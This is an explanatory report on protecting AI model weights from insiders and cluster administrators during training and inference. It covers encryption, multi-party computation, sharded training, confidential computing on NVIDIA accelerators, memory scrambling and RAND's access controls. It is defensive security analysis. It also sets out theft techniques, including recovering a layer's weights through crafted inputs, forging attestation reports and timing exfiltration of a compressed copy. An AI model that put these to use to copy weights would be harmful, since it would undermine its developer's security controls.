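Operators can remove some of these exposures by disabling crash dumps for training jobs, encrypting local drives and network traffic, and clearing memory between jobs. These measures don't stop the researcher or anyone with root access from reading the weights while the job runs.

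### Does direct transfer bypass encryption?

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage lets a drive or network card write directly into accelerator memory, bypassing the host's memory, though the processor still sets up each transfer. This direct path at least doubles peak bandwidth on some systems, according to NVIDIA's *Overview Guide*.

NVIDIA's *O_DIRECT Requirements Guide* limits direct transfer to data that the host's processor does not have to examine or change. Data that needs encryption, checksums or compression on the client must go through host memory. In those cases, the software falls back to a bounce buffer or, if the operator has disabled that option, returns an error, so direct transfer should not silently bypass encryption on the host. The guide does not name dm-crypt or fscrypt, but both normally run on the host's processor, so the same restriction should apply to them.

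In 2021, IBM's Storage Scale file system could not transfer encrypted files directly to GPU memory, according to IBM's *GPUDirect Storage (GDS) is available as a Technical Preview feature*. Reads of these files still worked, but they went through host memory and were slower. The notice covers a preview release, so later versions may differ.

The security risk comes from operators moving or removing the encryption to use the faster path. If they leave encryption to the storage servers, the storage administrator can read the weights again.

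The extra speed is rarely worth this for checkpoints. In an example from NVIDIA, the path through the processor carries 25 GB per second and the direct path carries 50. If 1,000 hosts share a 14 TB checkpoint equally, each loads 14 GB, which takes 0.56 seconds at the lower speed and 0.28 at the higher one. The slower path would also limit loading only if the shared storage could deliver more than 25 TB per second.

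A training program that encrypts the weights itself could still use direct transfer if the accelerator did the decryption. The ciphertext would go straight into accelerator memory, where NVIDIA allows data to be processed, giving checksums as an example. This would keep the incoming weights out of the host's memory and file cache. However, the data key would still have to reach the accelerator, probably through the host, and root could still copy the decrypted weights.

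### Why inference is easier to protect

Inference also needs plaintext weights. Guo and Tomlinson explain that the chip often has to reload a language model's weights from accelerator memory into its arithmetic units to produce each token. But the weights don't change during inference, so a service can decrypt them once at startup and never write them back to storage. A training job changes them at every step and must save them regularly, which creates new plaintext to protect each time.

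Inference also needs fewer machines per copy of the model. The 2 TB model fits in four hosts with eight accelerators each, with some room left for users' conversations, while the example training cluster has 1,000 hosts. A popular service runs many copies, but an operator can isolate each group of four hosts in the same way. In training, all 1,000 hosts exchange data constantly, and a fault in one can stop the whole job.

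How often the software changes may matter even more. An inference service can run the same program for weeks, so reviewers have time to examine it and a key service can release keys only to that version. Researchers change training code all the time, to fix a fault or try a new idea. If they make ten changes a day, someone has to approve ten new versions, or the key service has to release keys to code that nobody has reviewed.

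Inference has its own weakness because it accepts requests from outside customers. But protections that work for a small, stable inference service may fail in training, and a successful demonstration on one server is weak evidence that they won't.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertext. Basic RSA, for example, supports multiplication. With a toy key, encrypting a number means cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these ciphertexts gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting the product of the original numbers, 2 × 4 = 8, also gives 17.

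Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, and programmers can build any calculation from these. But each operation takes far more computation than it would on plaintext. The ciphertexts are much larger than the original numbers, and in the usual schemes they contain random noise that grows with each multiplication, so the software must periodically reduce it. The software must also approximate Adam's square root and division using many additions and multiplications.

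Experts disagree about whether the computational overhead of cryptographic protection is acceptable, and the two sources cited here give no measurements. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, a talk about inference, calls computing on encrypted data high-overhead but scalable. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider the overhead of cryptographic solutions prohibitive for large models that many participants train and run together.

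Training leaves little room for overhead. If it took ten times the computation, the $78 million training cost that RAND cites for GPT-4 would rise to $780 million, and a three-month run would take two and a half years on the same hardware. To make a convincing case for homomorphic training, researchers would need to measure a slowdown well below tenfold on a large model.

The resulting model would also be encrypted, so somebody would have to decrypt it to run it at normal speed, which would put the plaintext back in accelerator memory. Ganji adds that physical attacks, such as using a laser to cause faults in a chip, can still extract information from some encrypted computations, though the right cryptographic methods can stop these attacks.

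Multi-party computation divides each number among several machines, none of which can recover it alone. Suppose a weight is 42 and all arithmetic keeps the remainder after division by 97, as in Shamir's scheme. One machine receives the random number 60 and the other receives 79, because 60 + 79 = 139, which leaves 42. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each machine multiplies its own share:

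    Machine A:  3 · 60 = 180,   and 180 mod 97 = 83
    Machine B:  3 · 79 = 237,   and 237 mod 97 = 43
    Together:   83 + 43 = 126,  and 126 mod 97 = 29

The correct answer, 3 × 42 = 126, also leaves 29, and neither machine has learned the weight.

This multiplication adds little overhead because the input is public. After the first layer, the intermediate results depend on the weights and must also stay secret, since someone who knew a layer's inputs and outputs could solve for its weights. Multiplying two secret numbers requires the machines to exchange messages, so a deep model needs these exchanges in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes of every training step.

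The method also assumes that the machines' operators do not cooperate. An administrator with root on both machines could easily add the shares and recover the weights. A company would therefore need to give the shares to separately run data centres, and the machines' messages would have to travel between them.

### Splitting a model among many participants

Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research try to use sharding to protect the weights. They want strangers to train a model together over the internet without any of them ever holding a full set of weights.

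Each participant gets one stage, a block of consecutive layers. A dishonest participant could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving, rejoining under a new name and receiving another one. To prevent this, neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out.

For example, suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The stages agree on a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2, the second divides by 2, and both forget the number. Later they do the same with 4:

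| Time | First stage | Second stage | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| After the first change | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| After the second change | 48 | 0.625 | 30 |

Someone who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second would have a model that multiplies by 12 × 0.625 = 7.5. Real stages use a random invertible matrix T in place of a single number:

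    V ← V·T        U ← T⁻¹·U

V is the last weight matrix in one stage, and U is the first in the next stage. T and its inverse cancel when data passes from V to U.

Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a working set of stages:

    Without the changes:   (p·R·T)^S
    With the changes:      (T − 2) · (3·p·R)^S

In these formulas, p is the attacker's share of all machines, R is the number of replicas, S is the number of stages and T is now the number of time steps. When both chances are small, doubling T multiplies the first chance by 2^S, or about a million for 20 stages, but roughly doubles the second.

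The measured overhead is low. With Llama 3.2 1B, a model of about a billion parameters, a change every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to response time and 10 percent to accelerator memory use. In training tests with three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, the changes added 1.6 percent to training time and under 1 percent to memory use. The largest model finished with a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.16 without the changes.

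Two small models kept almost the same accuracy after 10,000 changes to their weights at 32-bit precision. At one change every 30 seconds, that would take about three and a half days. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable, so Long and colleagues keep a more precise copy of the weights on disk and apply the changes to that copy.

They also tried to repair Llama models assembled from mismatched layers. At first these predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Restoring them to a chosen accuracy took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to reach it from scratch. If the same fraction applied to a $78 million run, a thief would spend at least about $47 million and save up to $31 million. A test on billion-parameter models is weak evidence for that estimate at frontier scale.

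A different attack needs almost no computation. If the same input passes through a stage at two times, the attacker can compare the outputs and calculate the missing change. In the small example, an input of 1 produces 12 and later 48, so the change was a factor of 4. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical among strangers and easy to prevent. A company researcher who can rerun a fixed set of test questions could try it more easily.

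This method assumes that an attacker controls only a few machines, which is the main obstacle to using it in a shared cluster. Someone with root on all the hosts can copy every stage at the same moment, when all the changes cancel out. Anyone who can decrypt a complete checkpoint in shared storage gets the same result. The method could help against someone who has broken into a few hosts and gathers shards over several weeks, but not against the scheduler's administrator.

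The experiments were also simulations on a single machine, and the training tests used the Muon optimizer, which keeps only one moment. Adam's second moment tracks each weight separately, while the matrix T mixes weights together, so the method does not carry over directly to Adam. The method also has a safety drawback. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of a model that uses it.

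### Locking a few parameters

Another approach removes a small number of important weights and keeps them somewhere safe. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) describes one such method, AdaLoc. Its key is a list of positions in the model and the values that belong there, rather than a cryptographic key. Locking the model sets those weights to zero, and unlocking it writes the values back.

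In one test, a locked model sorted images into 100 categories with 1.02 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. AdaLoc also confines later updates to the weights in the key, so the owner can adapt a model by distributing a new key instead of resending the whole network.

The method protects against a thief who gets the locked file but not the key. To produce useful answers, the job has to restore the missing values, which puts the complete model in accelerator memory, where a root user can copy it. Wang and colleagues leave storing and releasing the key to trusted hardware or other systems.

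AdaLoc is even less suited to training a model from scratch, because each step normally changes weights throughout the network, while AdaLoc keeps everything outside the key fixed. The experiments covered image classifiers and language models such as BERT, which are far smaller than frontier models.

Ordinary encryption of the whole file is safer for stored checkpoints, because a thief with enough computing power and suitable data could try to retrain the weights missing from a locked checkpoint.

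## Can confidential computing hide plaintext weights from the people who run the cluster?

Confidential computing can hide plaintext weights from most of the people who run a cluster if they attack through software. Someone with root access to a host sees only ciphertext, even while the accelerators compute on plaintext. The protection is much weaker against people who can open the machines, and it doesn't stop an approved training program from writing the weights to a file. The performance overhead for large training runs is also uncertain, because the most detailed measurements cover at most eight accelerators.

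### From encrypted file to protected accelerator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server's processor is often a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never receives, so someone with root access to the host cannot read it. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

An accelerator is a separate chip with its own memory, so it needs a TEE of its own. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercially available GPU to have one, according to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. To join the two TEEs, the virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. On a host that trains part of the 2 TB model, the weights take this route:

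1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The training program runs inside it, and so does the driver, the software that controls the accelerators.
2. Each accelerator starts in confidential mode, which stops the host from reading its memory.
3. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a session key, and both produce attestation reports.
4. The key service checks the reports and sends the data keys to the virtual machine.
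5. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted shards through the host and decrypts them in its own protected memory.
6. The driver encrypts the weights again, this time with the session key, and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer in ordinary host memory.
7. The accelerator reads the ciphertext from the buffer, decrypts it and keeps the plaintext in its own memory.

When a checkpoint is saved, the accelerator encrypts the weights for the virtual machine, and the training program encrypts them again with a data key before sending them to storage. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves secure storage and network connections to the application.

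The same article claims that an administrator cannot expose the weights by inspecting memory, searching disks or using debugging tools. It does not claim to guarantee availability, since whoever runs the infrastructure can still stop a job or refuse to start it. Bartock and colleagues add that the protection against privileged software holds provided that the platform has current security patches and attestation has verified its configuration.

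Sources disagree about whether the weights in accelerator memory are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they are. According to *CloakLM*, the memory's contents stay in plaintext and the accelerator only controls who may read them, because encrypting every access would slow computation too much. The *CloakLM* account is more convincing because it draws on a separate security analysis of NVIDIA's design, while Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test security. The difference hardly matters for an administrator working through software, but it could determine whether someone with physical access to the memory can read the weights.

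### Native support or a bridge from the processor

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes two ways an accelerator can join a protected system.

An accelerator with native support, such as the H100, has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. The weights can reach it by two routes. In the one described above, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so both the processor and the accelerator need a TEE. In the other, only the accelerator can obtain the data key, and the host passes along ciphertext that it cannot decrypt. The processor then needs no TEE, which leaves much less software that could leak the weights.

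The other design is a bridge, for accelerators that have no TEE or don't use it. The processor's enclave takes sole control of the accelerator, either through hardware that blocks everyone else from the connection or by treating the whole virtual machine, accelerator included, as the protected area. The weights cross the connection unencrypted, so someone who taps it could read them, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design is "not airtight". If the whole virtual machine is the protected area, a flaw in its operating system or services could also expose the weights.

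The paper covers only inference, not training or the security of links between accelerators, which carry much of the sensitive traffic in a training run.

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) had proposed keeping weights encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so a company could encrypt weights that only particular GPUs could decrypt. A thief who copied the encrypted files could not use them on a rented GPU elsewhere, even one of the same type.

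OpenAI presented this as a goal that needed investment and did not claim to have built it. It called confidential computing on GPUs nascent and warned that the CPU versions had already had vulnerabilities. Its proposal also covers weights only until they are loaded onto the chip, so it protects them in storage and in transit better than during weeks of training.

### What three generations of NVIDIA hardware encrypt

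NVIDIA has extended encryption to more of the system over three generations of accelerators. Hopper, the generation of the H100, encrypts the link between host and accelerator. Blackwell, which includes the B200, also encrypts NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between accelerators. Rubin, the latest of the three, extends encryption to a whole rack.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
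| Link between host and accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, by NVIDIA's account |
| NVLink between accelerators | Unencrypted in the eight-accelerator mode | Encrypted | Encrypted, by NVIDIA's account |
| Largest protected group described | 8 accelerators, if the links between them are trusted | 8 accelerators in one host | 72 accelerators and 36 processors in one rack |
| Network between racks | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
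| Evidence | Tests on one accelerator, with emulation of several | Outside measurements of speed | Vendor claims in the trade press |

*CloakLM* describes encrypted NVLink as a feature of both Hopper and Blackwell. For Hopper, however, Lee and colleagues report that NVIDIA had documented encrypted training across several accelerators without publicly releasing the drivers for it. NVIDIA did release Protected PCIe, which works only with a fixed group of eight accelerators and treats the links between them as secure. Tapping those links takes physical access, so this gap is more useful to a technician than to someone with root.

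VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA announced at CES in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its processors and accelerators, and describes it as the first to offer confidential computing at that scale. The article gives no measurements of security or speed, so NVIDIA is the only source for the claim.

A rack of 72 accelerators could simplify inference, because the 2 TB model fits inside it with plenty of room left. The 16 TB that training requires may fit too, depending on how much memory each accelerator has. But training on thousands of accelerators still requires sending data between racks, and confidential computing doesn't encrypt that traffic.

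### What it costs to train under protection

The arithmetic runs at nearly full speed because the accelerators compute on plaintext. Most of the delay comes from encrypting the data they exchange.

In the arrangement that Lee and colleagues studied, every accelerator has a complete copy of a small model and trains it on different data. After each step, the accelerators have to add up their gradients. They do this in a ring. With n accelerators, each divides its gradients into n pieces and passes pieces to its neighbour n − 1 times, adding its own numbers to what it receives. Another n − 1 passes distribute the totals. On every pass, each accelerator encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so the work per training step is:

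    cryptographic operations per accelerator = k · 4 · (n − 1)

k is the number of passes around the ring in one step. Training software normally sends gradients in many small batches, so it can transmit some while still computing others. For GPT-2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, k is 142. With four accelerators, each must therefore perform 142 × 4 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step.

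This made training with four accelerators 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL, and 8.68 times slower on average across six image and language models. With eight accelerators, GPT-2-XL trained 81.8 times slower. Sending fewer, larger batches helped a great deal. In one setting, it reduced the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the total encryption overhead by 90 percent, although the overhead of each transfer rose by 60 percent.

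These slowdowns come from an emulation. Lee and colleagues had no drivers for the real system, so they wrote their own encryption software and ran it on the accelerators. They checked it against a real H100, and the results agreed within 16 percent for image models and about 1 percent for language models. But that check used a single accelerator, so it did not measure the speed of NVIDIA's own encryption between accelerators. GPT-2-XL also trained on just one example at a time per accelerator, which left little computation to overlap with the delays. The experiment explains well why sending many small encrypted messages is slow, but it is a poor guide to how chips with encryption built into their links will perform.

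Blackwell is such a chip, and Asad and Grunseid measured far smaller slowdowns on it. They ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, using one Intel Xeon 6767P host with eight B200s.

| Study | Hardware | Model and method | Accelerators | Time compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Emulation, checked on one H100 | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4 | 41.6 times |
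| | | GPT-2-XL, larger batches of gradients | 4 | 3.03 times |
| | | GPT-2-XL, larger batches of gradients | 2 | 1.62 times |
| | | GPT-2-XL, weights split between accelerators | 2 | 1.21 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 1.13 times |
| | | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 1.24 times |
| | | About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 8 | 1.11 times |

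Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between accelerators. They tested a common exchange that sums values across accelerators, the same kind that Lee and colleagues studied, and the rate fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They list this as a 10 percent loss, but it works out to 16 percent.

The 8-bit result may overstate how much protection slows 8-bit training. Even without protection, the 8-bit job took 14.5 seconds per step, compared with 13.95 for the 16-bit job, so its software was probably not well tuned. Asad and Grunseid's study is independent of NVIDIA, but they work for a company called Confidential.ai, which may have its own reasons to want the overhead of confidential computing to look small.

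A 13 percent slowdown would add about $10 million to the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Many developers would probably pay that to protect such a valuable model. The slowdown is also far below the tenfold overhead that would rule out homomorphic encryption.

### Why eight accelerators are not a cluster

In a cluster of 1,000 hosts, accelerators in different hosts normally exchange data through network cards that read accelerator memory directly. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this, so each message between hosts has to go from the accelerator to its host's processor, across the network to the other host's processor, and then to the other accelerator.

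The detoured data passes through the encrypted host link, which carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. Adding processor threads doesn't raise this rate, because only about one processor core at a time handles each accelerator's encryption.

A rough estimate for the 2 TB model shows how long the delay could be. The example cluster trains 20 replicas of the model on 400 accelerators each, so each accelerator has 5 GB of gradients to combine with those of its 19 counterparts. In a ring all-reduce, it sends 2 × 19/20 × 5 = 9.5 GB in every training step. This takes almost 1 second at 10 GB per second, compared with about 0.2 seconds at 50 GB per second, NVIDIA's example rate for direct transfer. The virtual machines must also encrypt the data for the network, which would add to the delay.

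An extra second per step is tolerable if steps last 30 seconds, but if they last 2 seconds, the loss is severe unless the cluster can compute while it sends data. Asad and Grunseid tested only one host, so their study doesn't show which case is closer to a real training run. They expect the delay to shrink with TDISP, an emerging standard that would let a confidential virtual machine use accelerators and network cards directly, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not support it.

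Loading checkpoints is a smaller concern. Each accelerator in a replica loads 35 GB of the 14 TB checkpoint. At 3.5 GB per second, the slowest rate in the study, the copy from host to accelerator takes 10 seconds instead of 0.7, once per restart.

Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of programs on the accelerator, because a profiler could leak protected data, and its restricted timers can return negative durations. Engineers diagnosing a slow job may be tempted to rerun it without protection. They should use a model with random weights for this, since it runs at the same speed and is worthless to a thief.

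Measured losses are smaller for inference, but those figures don't carry over to training. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference, but 34 to 39 percent for a small model on standard software. Much of the slowdown came from commands that the host sends to the accelerator, which each took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, 185 commands per step added about 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Better software can combine those commands into one or overlap them with other work, but it can't remove the encrypted exchanges between accelerators that slow down training.

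### People who can open the machines

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Their draft describes how to reach Security Level 5, the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting weights, which requires withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Bribing a data centre technician is an ordinary method for such an attacker.

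In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack. They attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems. These included keys for signing attestation reports, which let the researchers present an unprotected machine as a protected one. The forgery also undermined attestation of NVIDIA accelerators, which relies on a genuine TEE on the host. Intel and AMD replied that their products' protection did not cover physical attacks.

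That reply is consistent with what the companies had promised, but it does little to reassure a developer who rents accelerators and wants protection from the provider. The damage can also spread beyond the opened machine. A thief in another building who has a working attestation key and a stolen checkpoint could send the key service a forged report to request the data key.

A key service can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to individual machines on its list, and only over the cluster's internal network. OpenAI's idea of encrypting weights for particular GPUs would also reduce it. The operator still has to guard the listed machines with locks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on them alone.

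Encrypted links stop some physical attacks. *CloakLM* cites earlier research in which a device on the connection between host and accelerator recorded enough unencrypted traffic to reconstruct a model exactly. With confidential computing on, the device would record ciphertext. An attacker could still, in principle, read plaintext directly from accelerator memory, but this takes considerably more skill because the memory shares a package with the chip.

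### An accelerator that does not rely on its host

On Blackwell, the isolation of accelerator memory and the checking of code both depend on the TEE in the host's processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. A serious flaw in Intel's or AMD's design can therefore expose weights on an NVIDIA chip. Their draft asks for accelerators that protect the weights even if the host is compromised:

- **Identity and keys:** The accelerator has a hardware identity from the factory, stores its keys securely and can attest to its own state.
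- **Memory isolation:** The accelerator itself refuses access to its memory, whatever software the host runs.
- **Encrypted links:** Data travels between accelerators only as ciphertext.
- **Tamper protection:** The hardware protects the computing cores and the memory, where plaintext has to exist.
- **Code checks:** The accelerator verifies that only authorised code runs on it.

The weights would arrive encrypted from their origin, and the accelerator would decrypt them internally and encrypt them again before exporting them to the host. This extends the strictest form of native support in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper to training. The weights' security would no longer depend on the processor, its operating system and its driver all working correctly.

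Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, a promising step in this direction. The accelerator controls its own memory isolation, so users don't need to trust the host's processor. Its firmware also attests to the sequence of tasks the accelerator runs, because checking each task alone doesn't reveal whether someone has added, removed or reordered tasks.

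A research design is far from a finished product, and a company cannot add these features to chips it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security takes years to develop, so AI companies have to press vendors for it while the next chips are still being designed. For now, a cluster built on Blackwell needs both a secure processor TEE and a secure accelerator.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

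*CloakLM*, a software system from June 2026, is meant for an attacker who obtains the raw contents of accelerator memory. Such an attacker has the bytes but not the records of which bytes belong to which part of the model. Ordinarily those records are unnecessary, because AI software stores weights in long, orderly stretches. CloakLM breaks up that order in three ways:

- It loads the layers in a random order, so their addresses no longer show how they fit together.
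- It scatters each layer over physical memory in pages of 2 megabytes, and can reshuffle the pages while the model runs.
- It fills the spare capacity of the host link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory over that link.

The inference program still sees the weights in their normal order, because the accelerator translates each address to the right page.

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built CloakLM and tested it on NVIDIA L40S accelerators with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They reconstructed up to 11 GB of an unprotected model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time when CloakLM was running. For the 8-billion-parameter model, CloakLM reduced the share of memory in orderly stretches from 91 percent to 2 percent. Its extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to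 over 8 minutes.

They also tested an attack on the host link, using a small image classifier and simulated traffic instead of a physical device. The copy they reconstructed was right about half the time, down from 90 percent. This was no better than guessing, since the classifier had only two possible answers.

The overhead was low. Reshuffling took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and doing it once every 1,000 steps had a negligible effect on speed. The extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte of model.

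The result for 64 MB depends on how the attacker searches. That much memory is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. The attack in the test tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. An attacker who could tell from the pages' contents which ones belong together would need far fewer attempts. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may adapt, and they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy.

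CloakLM also assumes a trustworthy host. Anyone with root on the host can read the records of where each page went, so CloakLM does not protect against the administrators whom confidential computing is supposed to exclude. It is best used alongside confidential computing, as a second obstacle to someone who physically reads accelerator memory. CloakLM was designed for inference and leaves training to future work.

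### Approved code can still give the weights away

These protections keep outsiders away from a program that has the plaintext weights, but they don't control what that program does. An approved training program that copies the weights to an unencrypted file will still pass attestation.

The program doesn't need an obvious instruction to copy the weights, either. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines operations that are each authorised. Ordinary matrix multiplication shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has a weight matrix W with the rows (0.5, −1.2) and (0.3, 0.8). An approved operation multiplies an input by W, and another approved operation returns the result to the user:

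    (1, 0) · W = (0.5, −1.2)
    (0, 1) · W = (0.3, 0.8)

Two harmless-looking inputs have returned every weight in the layer. A researcher who writes training code can choose an inner layer's inputs this way, unlike a customer who sends text to a finished model. The researcher may have good reasons to do so, such as studying what a layer has learned.

As a defence, Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only fused kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator, and a fused kernel performs several operations at once without releasing the intermediate results. Reviewers would have to verify that no kernel leaks weights, alone or combined with others. This defence needs no help from the chipmaker, but Thiergart and colleagues concede in their draft that it may make software harder to build.

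Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the program in the enclave to use the weights only as needed for inference. They recommend letting every party inspect the program's source code, minimizing outside components, and proving that the running program matches the inspected code. The most direct proof is a reproducible build, in which independent builds of the same source produce identical files, as OPAQUE's did. Without this proof, an attacker who controls the build machine could insert a leak that reviewers of the source wouldn't see.

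Hiding plaintext weights from the people who run the cluster is realistic for inference, where one small loading program can serve many models, but much harder for training, where the code changes constantly. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to hide the weights even from its own staff, starting on the first day of training. The developer could train inside a TEE, or it could train on carefully secured ordinary servers, encrypt the finished model for use in an enclave, and destroy every plaintext copy. The second option avoids the overhead of confidential training, but anyone with root on those servers can take the weights before the plaintext copies are destroyed.

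## What restrains an insider whose jobs may read the weights?

A researcher whose job may read the weights can be restrained by limits on what the job may do with them and on how much data can leave the machines it runs on. Encryption cannot stop this researcher because the job is allowed to use the key, and confidential computing doesn't restrict what the job does with the decrypted weights.

An employee with valid access has already stolen secrets from an AI company, though not weights. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). He uploaded files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and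 May 2023, using routine credentials and approved tools, according to McConnell's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026). In October 2026, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access after an alleged attempt to bug OpenAI, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026). The attempt remains an allegation and concerns recording, not weights.

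### Using a model without reading its weights

Most people who work with a model need to run it or train it further, and they can do both without reading the weight files. For the third of its five security levels, RAND therefore recommends that even authorised users access the weights only through "permitted interfaces", which make copying difficult. RAND describes three kinds of interface.

The most restrictive option is to allow access to the weights only through a small set of functions that the security team has checked. For inference, a user sends text and gets tokens back. For fine-tuning, or further training of a trained model, RAND suggests two functions. The first runs the forward pass and returns the last layer's output. The researcher computes the loss and its gradient on a separate machine, then sends the gradient to the second function, which runs the backward pass. This lets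 the researcher use any loss without direct access to the weights.

The security team has to look for any function that could leak the weights, not only those that copy them outright. A function that returns one weight at a time is enough to steal the model if a researcher can call it a trillion times. Letting researchers submit their own loss function and see its value is also dangerous, because the function could return the model's output for inputs chosen to reveal the weights. The forward-pass function is harder to exploit in a large model, because the input goes through every layer before anything comes out.

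A second kind of interface lets researchers run any code on a server that can send out very little data. One limit RAND gives as an example is 400 KB per hour, at which copying out the 2 TB model would take 571 years. Its other example is much weaker, allowing each researcher 1 GB per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could export 600 GB a year, and a thief could shrink the model to 500 GB by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take that copy in ten months. The total for all users therefore matters more than each person's quota, and RAND suggests keeping it below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

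The third kind is a room with an isolated network. Engineers can run any code there and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. The protection relies on people being able to memorise or write down very little. The room suits work that needs the most flexibility, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

Someone still has to copy the weights occasionally, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. These measures don't protect stray copies, such as those Thiergart said researchers sometimes kept on their laptops.

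### Putting the work inside an enclave

In their draft for Security Level 5, Thiergart and colleagues build these ideas into the network's layout. The developer's whole research network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, only systems in a weight enclave may handle the weights of protected models. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of what a model's internal calculations mean) take place in the enclave. Less dangerous models and the researchers' ordinary work stay in the wider network.

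The enclave's machines run only code with a valid signature. The developer tests and reviews each program before someone with the signing key signs it. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher can't open a session on a host and type a command that copies a checkpoint.

A signature proves only that someone approved the program. Training code has to read every weight and write checkpoints, so a reviewer may not notice an extra copy among the legitimate ones. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. With this delay, an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose a malicious change, approve it and have it take effect overnight. The delay also has to apply to shortcuts, such as a command that forces a change through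 without review.

The most sensitive operations on protected models and their keys need two people. In the draft, at least one must be a weight custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Custodians also control physical access. Two must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and they escort everyone else. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing joint approval technically, for example by dividing knowledge of a key between people. Two custodians can still steal the model together, so the NIST guidance reproduced in the draft suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

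Each enclave occupies a single site and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Its connections to the wider network have a physical limit on outbound data, so anything too large for that limit has to leave on encrypted physical media. The media are a weak point because a portable drive can carry out the whole 2 TB model at once. The courier must not have the key, and someone other than the requester should approve the export.

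RAND's rules for its highest level are stricter about media. Each disc or drive may hold at most a hundredth of the model, or 20 GB in this case, and no more than 50 GB may leave the isolated network per month. The rules make an exception for a proposed device, similar to a hardware security module, that would run or fine-tune a model without releasing its weights, though RAND knew of no existing version in 2024. At 50 GB per month, the 4-bit copy could still leave in ten months, so the limit's protection depends on the several people who must review every export.

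### How long the weights would take to leave

The time a thief needs is the size of the copy divided by the speed of the link. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so at 10 gigabits per second the model leaves in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Slower links change this a great deal:

| Outbound limit | Full model (2 TB) | 4 bits per weight (500 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
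| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
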